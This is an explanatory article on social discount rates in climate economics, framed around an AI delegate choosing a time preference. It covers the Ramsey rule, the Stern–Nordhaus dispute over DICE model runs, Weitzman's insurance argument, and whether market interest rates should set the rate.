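# Social discount rates in climate economics and the choice of an AI system's time preference

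## What is a social discount rate made of?

An AI system that manages an endowment or plans a power grid for someone else has to weigh effects that arrive decades apart. Climate economists have long argued about how to do this. They disagree mostly about the *social discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the value of future costs and benefits measured in consumption or money.

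A *principal* is the person or body for whom somebody else decides. An *AI delegate* is an AI system that makes or recommends decisions on a principal's behalf. In the economists' models, the decision-maker is usually a planner acting for a whole society, including people who do not exist yet. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal attribute enormous variation in the valuation of long-run payoffs to disagreement about what that planner should care about, and they doubt that anyone can settle it cleanly.

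### Present value

Someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later. At that rate, then, £103 next year and £100 today are worth the same, and £100 is the *present value* of the later sum. (The example comes from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019).) For a sum that arrives t years from now, at a discount rate r, the formula is

present value = future amount / (1 + r)^t

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, use the same formula, with expected benefits minus expected costs in the numerator. The formula does not include inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) tells British officials to convert everything into constant prices before discounting.

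Distant harms have small present values mainly because of the exponent t in the formula. The table shows the present value of $1,000,000 of harm at various times in the future, for three discount rates. The lowest is the rate in the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, and the highest is close to the rate used by its best-known critic, the American economist William Nordhaus.

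| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $870,000 | $499,000 | $249,000 | $62,000 |
| 2% | $820,000 | $372,000 | $138,000 | $19,000 |
| 5.5% | $585,000 | $69,000 | $4,700 | $22 |

The present value of damage ten years away is about one and a half times as high at a discount rate of 1.4% as at 5.5%. For damage a hundred years away, it is more than fifty times as high. To prevent a million dollars of damage a century from now, a government using 1.4% should be willing to spend up to $249,000 today, while one using 5.5% should refuse to spend $5,000.

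The discount rate affects climate policy through the *social cost of carbon*, the discounted money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne emitted today does a little harm every year for a great many years. Economists estimate the harm in each year, convert it to a present value and add up the results. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, observe that the total is highly sensitive to the discount rate, and that economists who favour different rates arrive at radically different policies.

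### Deriving the Ramsey rule

So where does r come from? One answer is to read it off the interest rates in financial markets. The other is to build it from parts, and the standard way of doing so is the *Ramsey rule*:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is *pure time preference*, the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less because it comes later. The *growth rate* g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The *elasticity of marginal utility* η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving many economists treat as the origin of the subject. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the formula does not appear in Ramsey's paper.

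The derivation starts with a planner who wants to maximize everyone's total welfare over time. Welfare in any year depends on consumption per person, c, through a utility function u(c), which rises with c but gets flatter. The planner considers when it is worth moving one unit of consumption from this year to next year.

1. Taking away one unit today costs u′(c₀) of welfare. The symbol u′ stands for marginal utility, the welfare that one extra unit brings, and c₀ is today's consumption.
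2. The planner invests that unit and gets back 1 + r units next year. Each of them brings u′(c₁) of welfare, where c₁ is next year's consumption. Because this welfare comes a year later, the planner divides it by 1 + δ.
3. The move breaks even when the loss equals the gain: u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + δ). Rearranged, 1 + r = (1 + δ) × u′(c₀) / u′(c₁).
4. If consumption grows at the rate g, and marginal utility falls by about η percent for each one percent rise in consumption, then u′(c₀) / u′(c₁) equals (1 + g)^η.
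5. So 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. When the rates are only a few percent, this is very nearly 1 + δ + ηg.

With δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, the exact version gives 2.51% and the rule gives 2.5%. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, a philosopher's survey of the economic literature, derives the rule in continuous time, where this discrepancy disappears. A project raises total welfare if it returns more than the resulting rate, r, and lowers it if it returns less.

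The planner in this derivation looks only at average consumption in each year, which ignores inequality between people alive at the same time. She also considers only small changes. Climate change may be big enough to alter g, in which case the discount rate depends partly on the policy it is used to evaluate. Freeman and Groom warn the Treasury not to take the rule too literally, and describe it as a pragmatic simplification rather than an accounting identity.

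### Growth, and why a later dollar can be worth less

Of the three inputs, g is the most factual, but it is still hard to estimate. British consumption per person grew by 2.2% a year between 1949 and 2016 but by only about 1.7% a year between 1996 and 2016, according to figures HM Treasury cites. The Treasury uses 2% for g, while Freeman and Groom think 1.5% is more accurate. With η at 1, using 1.5% instead of 2% lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point, which raises the present value of harm a century away by about 60%.

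η is harder to pin down. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar; if η is 2, the value falls to a quarter. Greaves describes a thought experiment, due to the economist Anthony Atkinson, for finding out one's own η. Take money from someone who has £50,000 and carry it in a leaky bucket to someone who has £20,000. How much can leak out before the transfer stops being an improvement? A person who would tolerate a loss of 40% has an η of about 0.55. At 60% it is 1, and at 80% roughly 1.75.

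In the standard model, a single number, η, sets how much the planner dislikes risk, inequality between people living at the same time, and inequality between generations. This is a problem because someone could reasonably hold different views on the three. The measurements also differ. Greaves reports a study of people's insurance choices that implies an η between 2 and 4, while Britain's tax schedule in the late 1990s implies 1.3 to 1.4, assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to sacrifice equally. Beard and Kaczmarek would restrict η to the empirical question of how fast extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing, and would put any further concern for equality into δ. Greaves is more cautious about relying on the measurements, because the fact that people behave as if η were 2 does not by itself show that a planner ought to use 2.

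The product of η and g gives a reason to discount future money even if everyone's welfare counts equally. If consumption per person grows by 1.3% a year, roughly the *Stern Review*'s assumption, people a century from now will be about 3.6 times as rich as people today. With η at 1, an extra dollar will do each of them about 27% as much good as it would do someone now. A planner who cares equally about their welfare and that of her contemporaries should therefore value that dollar at about 27 cents. Cameron Hepburn likewise writes in *Resources* that a positive rate on consumption is appropriate as long as consumption keeps growing, even when the rate on wellbeing is zero.

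This also explains most of the drop from $1 million to $249,000 in the table. Growth alone reduces the million dollars to about $275,000, and Stern's δ of 0.1% reduces that by only about a tenth.

The Treasury discounts most costs and benefits in the first thirty years of a project at 3.5%, but effects on health and life at 1.5%. The lower rate leaves out only the growth term, ηg (which the Treasury writes as µg), because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people when their incomes rise.

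If people in the future turn out to be poorer than people today, g is negative, and the rule can give a later dollar more weight than a present one. Even in a richer world, particular goods can be worth more later. Greaves gives the example of a future with more manufactured goods and a worse natural environment, where an improvement to the environment may well be worth more than it is now. Average growth can also mislead, because rich people alive today would pay for much of any cut in emissions, and many of those who gain would be the poorest people of later generations, who may be little better off than the payers, if at all.

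### Pure time preference, and the risk that hides inside it

δ applies to welfare directly. Two headaches of equal severity, one this year and one a century from now, differ in nothing except their date, so growth gives the planner no reason to treat them differently. If she counts the later one for less, that is δ. At 0.1% a year, the later headache keeps about 90% of its weight. At 1.5% it keeps about 23%. (Those are, near enough, the values that Stern and Nordhaus used.) Whether δ should be above zero at all is a moral dispute that goes back well before climate change.

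People put different things into δ, so it isn't always a purely moral parameter. Stern's 0.1%, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain, is an assumed annual chance that humanity goes extinct for reasons unconnected with the policy under study. It includes no impatience. Over a hundred years, that risk adds up to about a 10% chance that nobody will be around to receive the benefit, which is the only reason his calculation discounts welfare a century away by about 10%. Better data on asteroids could therefore change Stern's δ without changing anyone's ethical views.

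HM Treasury uses separate terms for impatience (δ, 0.5%) and catastrophic risk (L, 1.0%). It calls their 1.5% total ρ (rho), a letter that other authors use for δ alone, so a rate of 1.5% in another document can be pure impatience. Impatience at 0.5% would leave welfare a century away with about 61% of its weight, and adding the risk allowance reduces that to 23%.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wanted to take extinction risk out of the discount rate and put it in the forecast instead. A benefit with a 90% chance of reaching anybody is then worth 90% of a certain one, without any discounting. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this is at one level a dispute about words, since the arithmetic comes out the same. They are right about the arithmetic if the risk is background risk, which the policy doesn't affect. If a policy changes the risk of extinction, a fixed yearly rate misses the effect, and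 the planner has to count that change among the policy's costs and benefits. Parfit's approach also makes it easier to tell facts from values, because it leaves in δ only what has to be defended on moral grounds.

### Mistaking δ for the whole rate

Economists mostly discount goods and money, while philosophers mostly discount welfare. Both call their rate "the discount rate", so the two are easy to confuse. The *Stern Review* discounted welfare at 0.1% a year (its δ) and money at 1.4%, but many readers took it to recommend a discount rate of 0.1%, according to *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, an article on the Review's method. A reader who applies 0.1% to a million dollars of damage in a hundred years gets a present value of $905,000, more than three and a half times the value at 1.4%.

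Specialists mix up these terms too. In the abstract of his first response to the Review, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus wrote that Stern's recommendations depended on a "near-zero social discount rate". In the journal version, published the following year, the phrase was "time discount rate".

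## Why did Stern and Nordhaus recommend such different climate policies?

In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and head of the government's economic service, and *Debating Climate Economics* notes that nothing in his background suggested he would make a radical departure. His Review, published in late 2006, called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, arguing that the damage avoided would far outweigh the cost. Nordhaus, who had built the best-known economic model of climate change, thought governments should start with modest cuts and make deep ones in later decades.

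In *Climate Economics*, Heal (2008) guessed that economists had written more papers on climate change in the year after the Stern Review than in all of history before it. Much of the criticism was about Stern's discount rate rather than his climate science.

### The Review's numbers

Stern's rate of 1.4% combined a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3% a year. He thought only the risk of extinction could justify counting later people's welfare for less. The growth figure comes from a projection in which consumption per person rises from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200.

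His headline result was that unchecked emissions would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of GDP, and perhaps as much as 20%, "now and forever". Earlier studies had put the cost at around 1% of future GDP. The phrase "now and forever" confused many readers, and Sterner and Persson explain it in *An Even Sterner Review*. Stern's team projected consumption with and without climate damage. The gap between the two paths starts small and widens over time, so no single percentage describes it. The team therefore added up the discounted welfare along the damaged path and looked for a third path that had the same total but grew at the undamaged rate. This third path starts below today's consumption, and the headline figure is the constant percentage by which it stays below the undamaged path.

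Stern's 5% figure converts losses from distant centuries into an equivalent loss in the present, and its size depends heavily on δ and η. It was not a prediction that anyone would lose 5% of their income in 2006. Richard Tol, one of the Review's fiercest critics, called this way of presenting the results "preposterous". Sterner and Persson are less harsh, but they see why it is tempting, because few people would worry about being only eleven times as rich in 2200 instead of thirteen times.

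The same calculations gave a social cost of carbon of about $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide if emissions continued as usual.

### Nordhaus's policy ramp

Nordhaus's model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated Model of Climate and the Economy), links a model of economic growth to a simple climate model. In each period the world can consume its output, invest it in ordinary capital such as factories, or spend it on cutting emissions. DICE computes the combination that maximizes total discounted welfare, and the corresponding carbon price is the "optimal" one.

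In the 2007 version of his model, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, choosing the pair so that the model's returns on capital would be close to real returns of about 5.5% a year. The optimal carbon price was $35 per tonne in 2015, rising to $85 in 2050 and $206 in 2100. Nordhaus called this pattern a policy ramp. The reasoning is that ordinary capital earns a good return in the early decades, so the world does better to invest in it first and pay for deep emissions cuts later, when the world is richer and the damage is closer.

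Nordhaus's prices are per tonne of carbon, though, while Stern's is per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns. Nordhaus's $35 is therefore less than $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with Stern's $85.

### Splitting the gap

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. Only about a third of that gap comes from δ, the parameter that reflects Stern's moral stand on future generations.

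| Part of the Ramsey rule | Stern | Nordhaus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| ηg | 1 × 1.3% = 1.3% | 2 × 2.0% = 4.0% | 2.7 points |
| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 5.5% | 4.1 points |

The 2.0% is the growth rate that Nordhaus's other figures imply. Because the rule multiplies η and g, their shares of the 2.7 points depend on which is changed first. Starting from Stern's numbers, raising η to 2 adds 1.3 points, and then raising growth to 2% adds 1.4. In the opposite order, growth adds 0.7 and η adds 2.0.

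If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else in the rule, his discount rate would have fallen to 4.1%, and the present value of a million dollars of harm a century away would have risen from $4,700 to about $18,000. At Stern's own discount rate, the present value is $249,000.

Several critics thought Stern's η was too low, including Partha Dasgupta, who argued that Stern's parameters implied implausibly high saving. Sterner and Persson find this complaint ironic, because economists assessing a school or a road usually value a dollar equally whoever receives it, which amounts to setting η at zero. Discounting is the big exception, and there a high η favours the people who would otherwise have to pay now. Anyone who marks down climate damage because its victims will be rich should, by the same logic, mark it up where the victims are poor, as on the coast of Bangladesh. Stern cited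 other people's estimates that weighting for poverty would raise damages by 25 to 50%, but he left the weights out of his main calculation.

Growth is less of a moral question, but its rate is still disputed. Heal reports the economist Karl-Göran Mäler's argument that historical growth figures are too high because national accounts leave out the depletion of forests, soils and other natural capital. If he is right, forecasts that extend those figures make the discount rate too high as well. Heal applies this criticism in particular to Nordhaus's productivity assumptions.

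### Three runs of DICE

The Ramsey arithmetic treats growth as given. In DICE, the growth of consumption depends on how much the world saves, so a modeller can't directly set the discount rate to 5.5%. Heal points out that in models of the whole economy, the modeller chooses δ and the shape of the utility function, and the discount rate on consumption is an output. Finding out how much these parameters matter requires running the model again, which Nordhaus did in the journal version of his critique.

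| Run | δ | η | Optimal carbon price in 2015, per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE as calibrated | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| DICE with Stern's parameters | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| DICE with Stern's δ, and η refitted to market returns | 0.1% | well above 2 | slightly more than in the first run |

The second run, which put Stern's δ and η into Nordhaus's model, raised the carbon price tenfold, to $360 per ton of carbon, and the optimal cut in emissions for 2015 from 14% to 53%. That price is about $98 per tonne of carbon dioxide, close to Stern's own $85, even though his team used a different model with different damage estimates. This is good evidence that discounting, rather than climate science or the cost of clean energy, explains most of the difference between the two policies.

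Nordhaus objected that the second run made the model's economy unrealistic, with too much saving and too low a return on capital. For the third run, he therefore kept δ at 0.1% and raised η until returns matched the market again. With growth at 2%, the Ramsey rule requires an η of about 2.7, since 0.1% + 2.7 × 2% = 5.5%. The optimal policy was then almost identical to that of the first run.

The planner in the third run gives a person born in 2100 practically the same weight as a person alive today. She still makes only modest cuts, because she expects that person to be much richer, and with a high η she sees little point in asking the poor to give money to the rich. If ordinary capital returns 5.5% and a cut in emissions returns 3%, she also leaves later generations better off by investing in the capital. A near-zero δ therefore leads to Stern's policy only when combined with a low η or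 a reason to think that climate damage is worse than modelled in DICE.

The match between the first and third runs depends on growth, because a high η leads a planner to discount the future more only if she expects people to be richer. If growth slows to 1%, the first run's parameters give a discount rate of 3.5% and the third's give 2.8%. If growth stops, the rates are 1.5% and 0.1%.

A high η also has consequences that hardly anyone accepts in other contexts. Sterner and Persson imagine one person who is a hundred times as rich as another. With η at 1, an extra dollar does the poorer person a hundred times as much good as it does the richer one. With η at 2, the ratio is 10,000, and by the same formula it is about 250,000 with η at 2.7. A government that believed this would tax its rich citizens and send aid abroad on a far larger scale than any government has. Nordhaus could answer that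 he picked η to fit returns on capital, not as a theory of justice. In that case, the third run shows what follows from fitting market returns, but whether a planner ought to fit them is still an open question.

### Goods that money cannot replace

Sterner and Persson kept a high discount rate and asked whether Nordhaus's policy would still hold if they changed what counted as damage in the model.

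Models like DICE treat all consumption as a single good, so an extra dollar's worth of phones fully makes up for a dollar's worth of lost wetland. Sterner and Persson think this is wrong for things like clean water, biodiversity and pollination, and they use food to show why. Agriculture accounts for about 24% of world GDP, so losing 1% of it might cost 0.24% of GDP. Losing half of it would cost far more than 12%, because food prices would rise sharply as people outbid each other for what was left.

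They split consumption in DICE into ordinary goods, C, and environmental goods, E. How easily one can stand in for the other depends on a number σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. In their utility function the price of E relative to C is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ), so it rises at the yearly rate

(growth of C − growth of E) / σ

They set σ at 0.5. If ordinary consumption grows by 2% a year and the environment stays as it is, environmental goods become 4% more expensive every year. At a discount rate of 5.5%, the present value of a lost environmental good therefore falls by only about 1.5% for each year of delay. With Nordhaus's η of 2, this rate equals his δ. The growth term drops out because people are not getting richer in environmental goods. If the environment deteriorates, the rate is lower still and can become negative.

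To test how this affects policy, Sterner and Persson assumed that people now get 10% of the value of their consumption from the environment. They doubled DICE's damage estimate for 2.5°C of warming, from about 1% of GDP to about 2%, as Stern's treatment of non-market harm suggested. For the high discount rate, they used one of Nordhaus's earlier choices, a δ that starts at 3% and declines slowly. This made the test harder than it would have been with the rate in the 2007 version of DICE.

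| Assumptions | Carbon dioxide in 2100 (parts per million) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| High δ, one kind of good | over 600 | eventually above 3.5°C |
| Stern's δ, one kind of good | just under 450 | stays almost below 2°C |
| High δ, environment as a separate good | about 450 | slightly over 2°C, then falling |

In the last case, emissions start out higher than with Stern's δ, but later fall lower as the environment gets more expensive.

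The result depends on σ. When σ is 1, the effect of relative prices almost disappears and emissions again look like Nordhaus's. Sterner and Persson admit that σ is hard to estimate for something as broad as "the environment", but they argue for a low value. If some environmental goods are easy to replace and others are not, the irreplaceable ones will make up a growing share of total value as they get scarcer, so an average across all goods understates the problem. Raising the environment's share from 10% to 20% brings emissions to zero by 2075.

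They also think the damage estimates are too low. In the original DICE, the non-market effects of 2.5°C of warming were a small net benefit. In Tol's model, the largest damage was the cost of extra air conditioning in developing countries. Neither Stern nor his critics had put a price on wars or mass migration.

### Insurance against ruin

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, agreed with Nordhaus that Stern's discount rate was very low. But in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argued that economists knew much less than they supposed about which interest rate to use. He also thought that a less formal part of the Stern Review, which dealt with uncertainties that are hard to measure, made the better case for Stern's conclusions.

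Weitzman proposed treating climate policy as insurance, whereas most of the debate had treated it as a way of moving consumption from a poorer present to a richer future. He suggested asking how much to spend to offset a small chance of a catastrophe that ordinary savings could not make up for. People insure their houses even though they expect to pay in more than they get back, because the payout comes when they need it most.

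The possibility of catastrophe changes the role of η, because a high η makes an extra dollar more valuable to people who are poorer than we are. If a catastrophe cut consumption to half of today's level, a dollar would do four times as much good as it does now with η at 2, and about six and a half times as much with η at 2.7. Nordhaus's three runs leave out this effect because they follow a single expected path on which people keep getting richer. The planner in his third run seemed unconcerned about climate change, but would pay more than Stern's planner to prevent a catastrophe. How much more depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knew.

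### How Stern's team replied

Critics also faulted other parts of the Review's analysis. In *A Review of the Stern Review*, the economists Richard Tol and Gary Yohe called the low discount rate merely "debatable", but they were harsher about two errors they blamed on substandard analysis. They said Stern's team had counted risk twice and had assumed that societies would be no better at coping with climate change after two centuries or more of development. They also thought the team had understated the cost of cutting emissions, partly by adding up the costs over too short a period.

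Stern's team answered in a series of articles. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), they said that their case rested first on a detailed study of physical effects, such as changes to water supplies, sea level and extreme weather, and only second on the aggregate model. They called modelling of that kind "grossly simplistic". This is a fair description of the Review as a whole, but it doesn't justify the headline figure of 5 to 20%, which came from the aggregate model and which Stern's team had chosen to lead with.

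In their final rejoinder, *Right for the Right Reasons*, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) answered the suggestion that Stern had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. They argued that action costs much less than inaction even within formal models, and that their critics had failed to take risk and ethics seriously at the same time. The criticism has some merit, since Nordhaus's third run changes the ethical assumptions but keeps a single path for the future, and Weitzman takes the risk seriously but doubts the low discount rate.

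### Where the two sides went next

By 2008 Heal thought the debate had identified some conditions sufficient to justify strong action, though he wanted more work on how warming damages natural capital. He also relayed a point from the economist Duncan Foley that makes the conflict between generations less severe. Polluters don't pay for the harm greenhouse gases do, so the economy is inefficient, and it must in principle be possible to correct this and leave everybody better off, including people alive today. Governments may not be able to arrange the necessary compensation, however.

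Stern moved further from the kind of calculation that had made the Review famous. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 1* (2014), he drew on a broad range of ethical perspectives and treated climate change as a problem of managing risk on an immense scale. By then he also thought that a model with a single consumption good could not sensibly handle a problem in which lives were at stake.

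Nordhaus later kept the same model but changed its parameters. In DICE-2023, which he built with the economist Lint Barrage, δ is 0.1% and η is 0.95, almost exactly the values Stern used in 2006. The discount rate for climate policy still starts at about 4.5%. With growth near 2%, δ and ηg account for only about 2 percentage points of that. The other 2.5 points are an adjustment for risk. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that ordinary capital earns a risk premium of 5 points and that spending on climate policy is half as risky. This assumption reflects the idea that cutting emissions is most valuable when the economy has done well, since a bigger economy has more to lose from warming. Weitzman's insurance argument rests on the opposite assumption, that cutting emissions is most valuable when things have gone badly.

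## Can market interest rates settle how patient a society should be?

Nordhaus chose δ and η to match the returns investors earn, while Stern started from a moral view about future generations. Economists call Nordhaus's approach *descriptive* and Stern's *prescriptive*. The labels come from *Intertemporal Equity, Discounting, and Economic Efficiency* (Arrow, Cline and colleagues, 1996), a chapter in a report by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeats the chapter's definitions, in which a prescriptive rate is one people ought to apply and a descriptive rate is one savers and investors do apply. According to the IPCC's *Discounting*, part of an intermediate assessment, the 1996 chapter linked the prescriptive approach to rates of around 2 to 3% and the descriptive approach to rates of at least 6%.

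Kenneth Arrow and his co-authors on the chapter did not agree with one another. He later wrote that their discussions had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement". The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the same volume called the choice of rate partly "a question of values" and said it was likely to remain unresolved.

Economists who favour market rates make three separate arguments. They say that other investments would do more for future people than cutting emissions would, that a government should not be more patient than its citizens, and that it should judge all its projects by the same standard.

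### The better investment

Suppose a government can spend $1,000 on cutting emissions and prevent $19,000 of damage a century from now, a return of about 3% a year. If ordinary capital earns 5.5% a year, the same $1,000 would grow to about $211,000 over that century, so the people alive then would be better off with the money.

Gollier and Hammitt (2014), in *The long run discount rate controversy*, give the general version of the argument. A project costs C today and brings a certain benefit B in t years. The government pays for it by withdrawing C from capital that earns a safe return r. Nobody consumes less today, but people in year t lose what the capital would have become, C × e^(rt) with continuous compounding. They gain overall only if B is larger than that, so r is the right discount rate. The same reasoning counts against a discount rate of zero, because a project that only returns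 its cost leaves future people poorer if it is paid for out of productive capital.

Both benefits arrive on the same date, so this argument doesn't require weighing one generation against another. Even a planner with a δ of zero should prefer the larger benefit. Greaves mentions that Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate spending, has similarly argued that many unfunded projects in developing countries offer higher returns than cutting emissions.

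But the other investment helps future generations only if somebody makes it and leaves it alone for a hundred years. If the government rejects the emissions cut and people spend the money instead, their descendants suffer the damage and inherit no fund. Even if a fund were set up, any government during that century could spend it. Millner and Heal point out that cost-benefit analysis often asks only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers, and that the necessary transfers are almost always infeasible.

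Defenders of the market rate can reply that saving too little is a reason for a society to save more, not to pick a poor investment. Greaves separates two questions. A planner can use the Ramsey rule to decide whether the project is better than consuming the money now, but has to compare returns to decide whether it is better than another investment. A planner who uses Stern's 1.4% will find that the 3% project is better than consumption but worse than investing in capital. The defenders are right about that ranking, but a planner can choose only among options that exist. If nobody is going to set up the fund, the relevant comparison is with consumption. Gollier and Hammitt likewise recommend the market rate for a project that displaces investment and the Ramsey rule for one that displaces consumption. Whether a project displaces investment or consumption is a factual question, though over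 a century the answer depends on what future governments do.

The 5.5% is also too high as a measure of how much capital benefits future people, because it leaves out the damage from factories' own emissions. In a simple model by Millner and Heal, the return to society equals the private return multiplied by (1 − σ), where σ is the climate damage per unit of output (not the σ of the previous section). If the damage were 10% of the value of output, a private return of 5.5% would mean a return to society of about 5%. This correction is modest, but nobody can read σ off market prices, and estimating it means valuing future climate damage, which requires a view about the discount rate.

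### Deferring to savers

In Greaves's account of the democratic argument, interest rates reflect how much people want in return for giving up consumption now, and a democratic government should use the rate its citizens reveal.

Millner and Heal show that in a perfect market, everybody ends up willing to trade money today for money later at the same rate, even though some save far more than others. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and someone would give up a dollar today for $1.03 next year. She will save. This leaves her less to spend now and more to spend later, so each further dollar is harder to give up, until she wants the full $1.05. An impatient person borrows, with the opposite effect, until he wants the same $1.05. The market rate is therefore the rate at which each person is willing to trade after saving or borrowing, not just an average of their opinions. A planner who used 1.4%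 would override every one of these people, which critics of the prescriptive approach call paternalism.

However, a person who saves for retirement is trading one part of her own life against another, whereas in climate policy most of the people who pay are not the people who benefit. Someone may neglect her own future without thinking that other people's futures don't matter. Gollier and Hammitt argue that people may discount their own future welfare, but that this is no reason for the government to penalize future generations.

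People also save for their children, so market rates may reflect some concern for later generations. Millner and Heal examine a case favourable to the market, in which everybody cares about their own consumption and their children's welfare. If parents give their children's welfare half the weight of their own consumption, a grandchild's consumption gets a quarter of the weight, and that of a descendant ten generations away gets less than a thousandth. A government that defers only to people alive today adopts these weights.

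If the planner also gives the child's and the grandchild's own preferences a weight of one fifth each, the grandchild's consumption counts for 0.55 instead of 0.25. Of that total, 0.25 comes through the grandparent's preferences, 0.1 through the child's, and 0.2 through the grandchild's own. Any planner who gives every generation's preferences some direct weight is more patient than the people alive today. Millner and Heal describe leaving out future generations' preferences as a kind of "tyranny of the present".

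Future people can't take part in today's markets, but a planner can still consider what they would want. Feng and Ke (2018) prove in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* that a planner can discount at a constant rate and agree with any preference that everyone in every generation shares, without ignoring anyone. A planner therefore can't justify deferring only to the living by claiming that no consistent alternative exists.

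Market prices also depend on what people believe. Millner and Heal cite a study in which the price of American farmland responded more strongly to forecasts of climate change in counties where more residents believed in global warming. A government that used such prices to value the future would defer to people's factual mistakes as well as their preferences.

### What a low rate implies for people alive today

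Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows a drawback of letting people be as impatient as they like about their own lives while the government uses a low rate for everyone else. Because generations overlap, a view about the future implies a view about the young and the old today. Her example uses a social discount rate of 1.5% and a market rate of 6%.

1. At 1.5%, $100 for an 80-year-old today is worth as much to the planner as $244 for an 80-year-old sixty years from now.
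2. The person who will be 80 in sixty years is 20 today. If she can save at 6%, she regards $244 at the age of 80 as worth about $7.40 now.
3. A planner who respects her choices about her own life has to accept that trade. The planner must therefore consider $7.40 for a 20-year-old as good as $100 for an 80-year-old.

Eden gets $6 rather than $7.40 because she uses an approximation. If young people can't borrow as much as they want, the figure is lower still, since money now is worth even more to them.

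Her result holds for almost any form of individual preferences, and the planner doesn't have to be a utilitarian. In the standard utilitarian model, the best policy gives 80-year-olds a tenth of the consumption of 20-year-olds if people discount their own future welfare at 4% a year, η is 1, and the planner gives all generations equal weight.

Governments do not favor the young in this way. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker notes in *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?* that Medicare and Social Security, which mainly benefit older Americans, take up 35% of the US federal budget. A government could postpone the problem by treating all ages equally today while still using an average rate of 1.5% over 120 years, but in sixty years it would have to value less than a dollar for a 20-year-old as much as $100 for an 80-year-old.

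Eden sees four ways to resolve the conflict. Society could accept that the young should have priority, discount future generations, or overrule people's decisions about their own saving. It could also give up the idea that one ranking of outcomes should govern every decision. It could then treat ages equally when it sets pensions and take a long view in climate policy.

Governments already subsidize retirement saving, so overruling savers would not be a radical departure. Decker argues that this is justified because people neglect their future selves much as they neglect strangers. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy have a subtler argument, which Millner and Heal find powerful. A 70-year-old may wish she had saved more at 30, but she can no longer act on that wish, so it doesn't affect market prices. A planner who weighs her preferences at both ages will often be more patient than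 the market, and need not assume that any of her choices was a mistake.

Decker adds that people discount money due in old age partly because they may not live to receive it. If so, the 6% rate understates how much they care about their old age.

Eden's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants both a low social rate and complete deference to savers, but it doesn't establish that the market rate is right. Using the market rate removes the conflict between age groups by giving less weight to people not yet born.

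### One standard for all public projects

Suppose a government discounts the benefits of roads at 3.5% and those of climate policy at 1.4%. It will reject a road that returns 3% a year and accept an emissions cut that returns 2%. If each costs £1 million and pays off in fifty years, the road would give people £4.4 million and the emissions cut £2.7 million. The government could give the same people £1.7 million more at no extra cost by building the road instead.

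This is a good objection to using a special rate for the climate, but it leaves open which rate to use for everything. The government could discount both projects at 3.5% or both at 1.4%. If it chose 1.4%, many more projects would pass, and the taxes or borrowing to pay for them might displace private investment that earns more. The argument for a market rate then depends on opportunity cost again.

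Consistency also requires equal rates only for benefits that arrive at the same time and carry the same risk. Millner and Heal criticize the American practice of applying constant rates of 3% and 7%, because yields on safe bonds almost always vary with the length of the loan. They cite evidence from housing in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can choose between a permanent freehold and a long lease. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on a similar home shows what buyers will pay now for ownership that starts in a century. Stefano Giglio and colleagues used these differences to estimate a discount rate of about 2.6% for such distant benefits, although property returned 6% a year on average. A million dollars received in a century is worth about $77,000 today at 2.6% and $2,900 at 6%.

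### Safe and risky returns

Even over one year, there is no single market rate to follow. Gollier and Hammitt report these average returns after inflation for 1900 to 2006.

| Country | Government bills (up to one year) | Ten-year government bonds | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Denmark | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| France | −2.9% | −0.3% | 3.7% |
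| Japan | −2.0% | −1.3% | 4.5% |

British bonds returned slightly less than Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, while British shares returned slightly more than Nordhaus's 5.5%. An economist could therefore take a strictly descriptive approach and still arrive at Stern's rate, simply by looking at bonds. (The negative figures don't mean that French and Japanese lenders were happy to lose money, since inflation can turn out higher than lenders expect.)

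Shares earn more than bonds on average because they tend to do badly in recessions, when people can least afford losses. Investors want a higher return for bearing this risk. The extra return, called the *risk premium*, was 4.7 percentage points a year in the United States. Treating it as a payment for waiting makes investors look much more impatient than they are.

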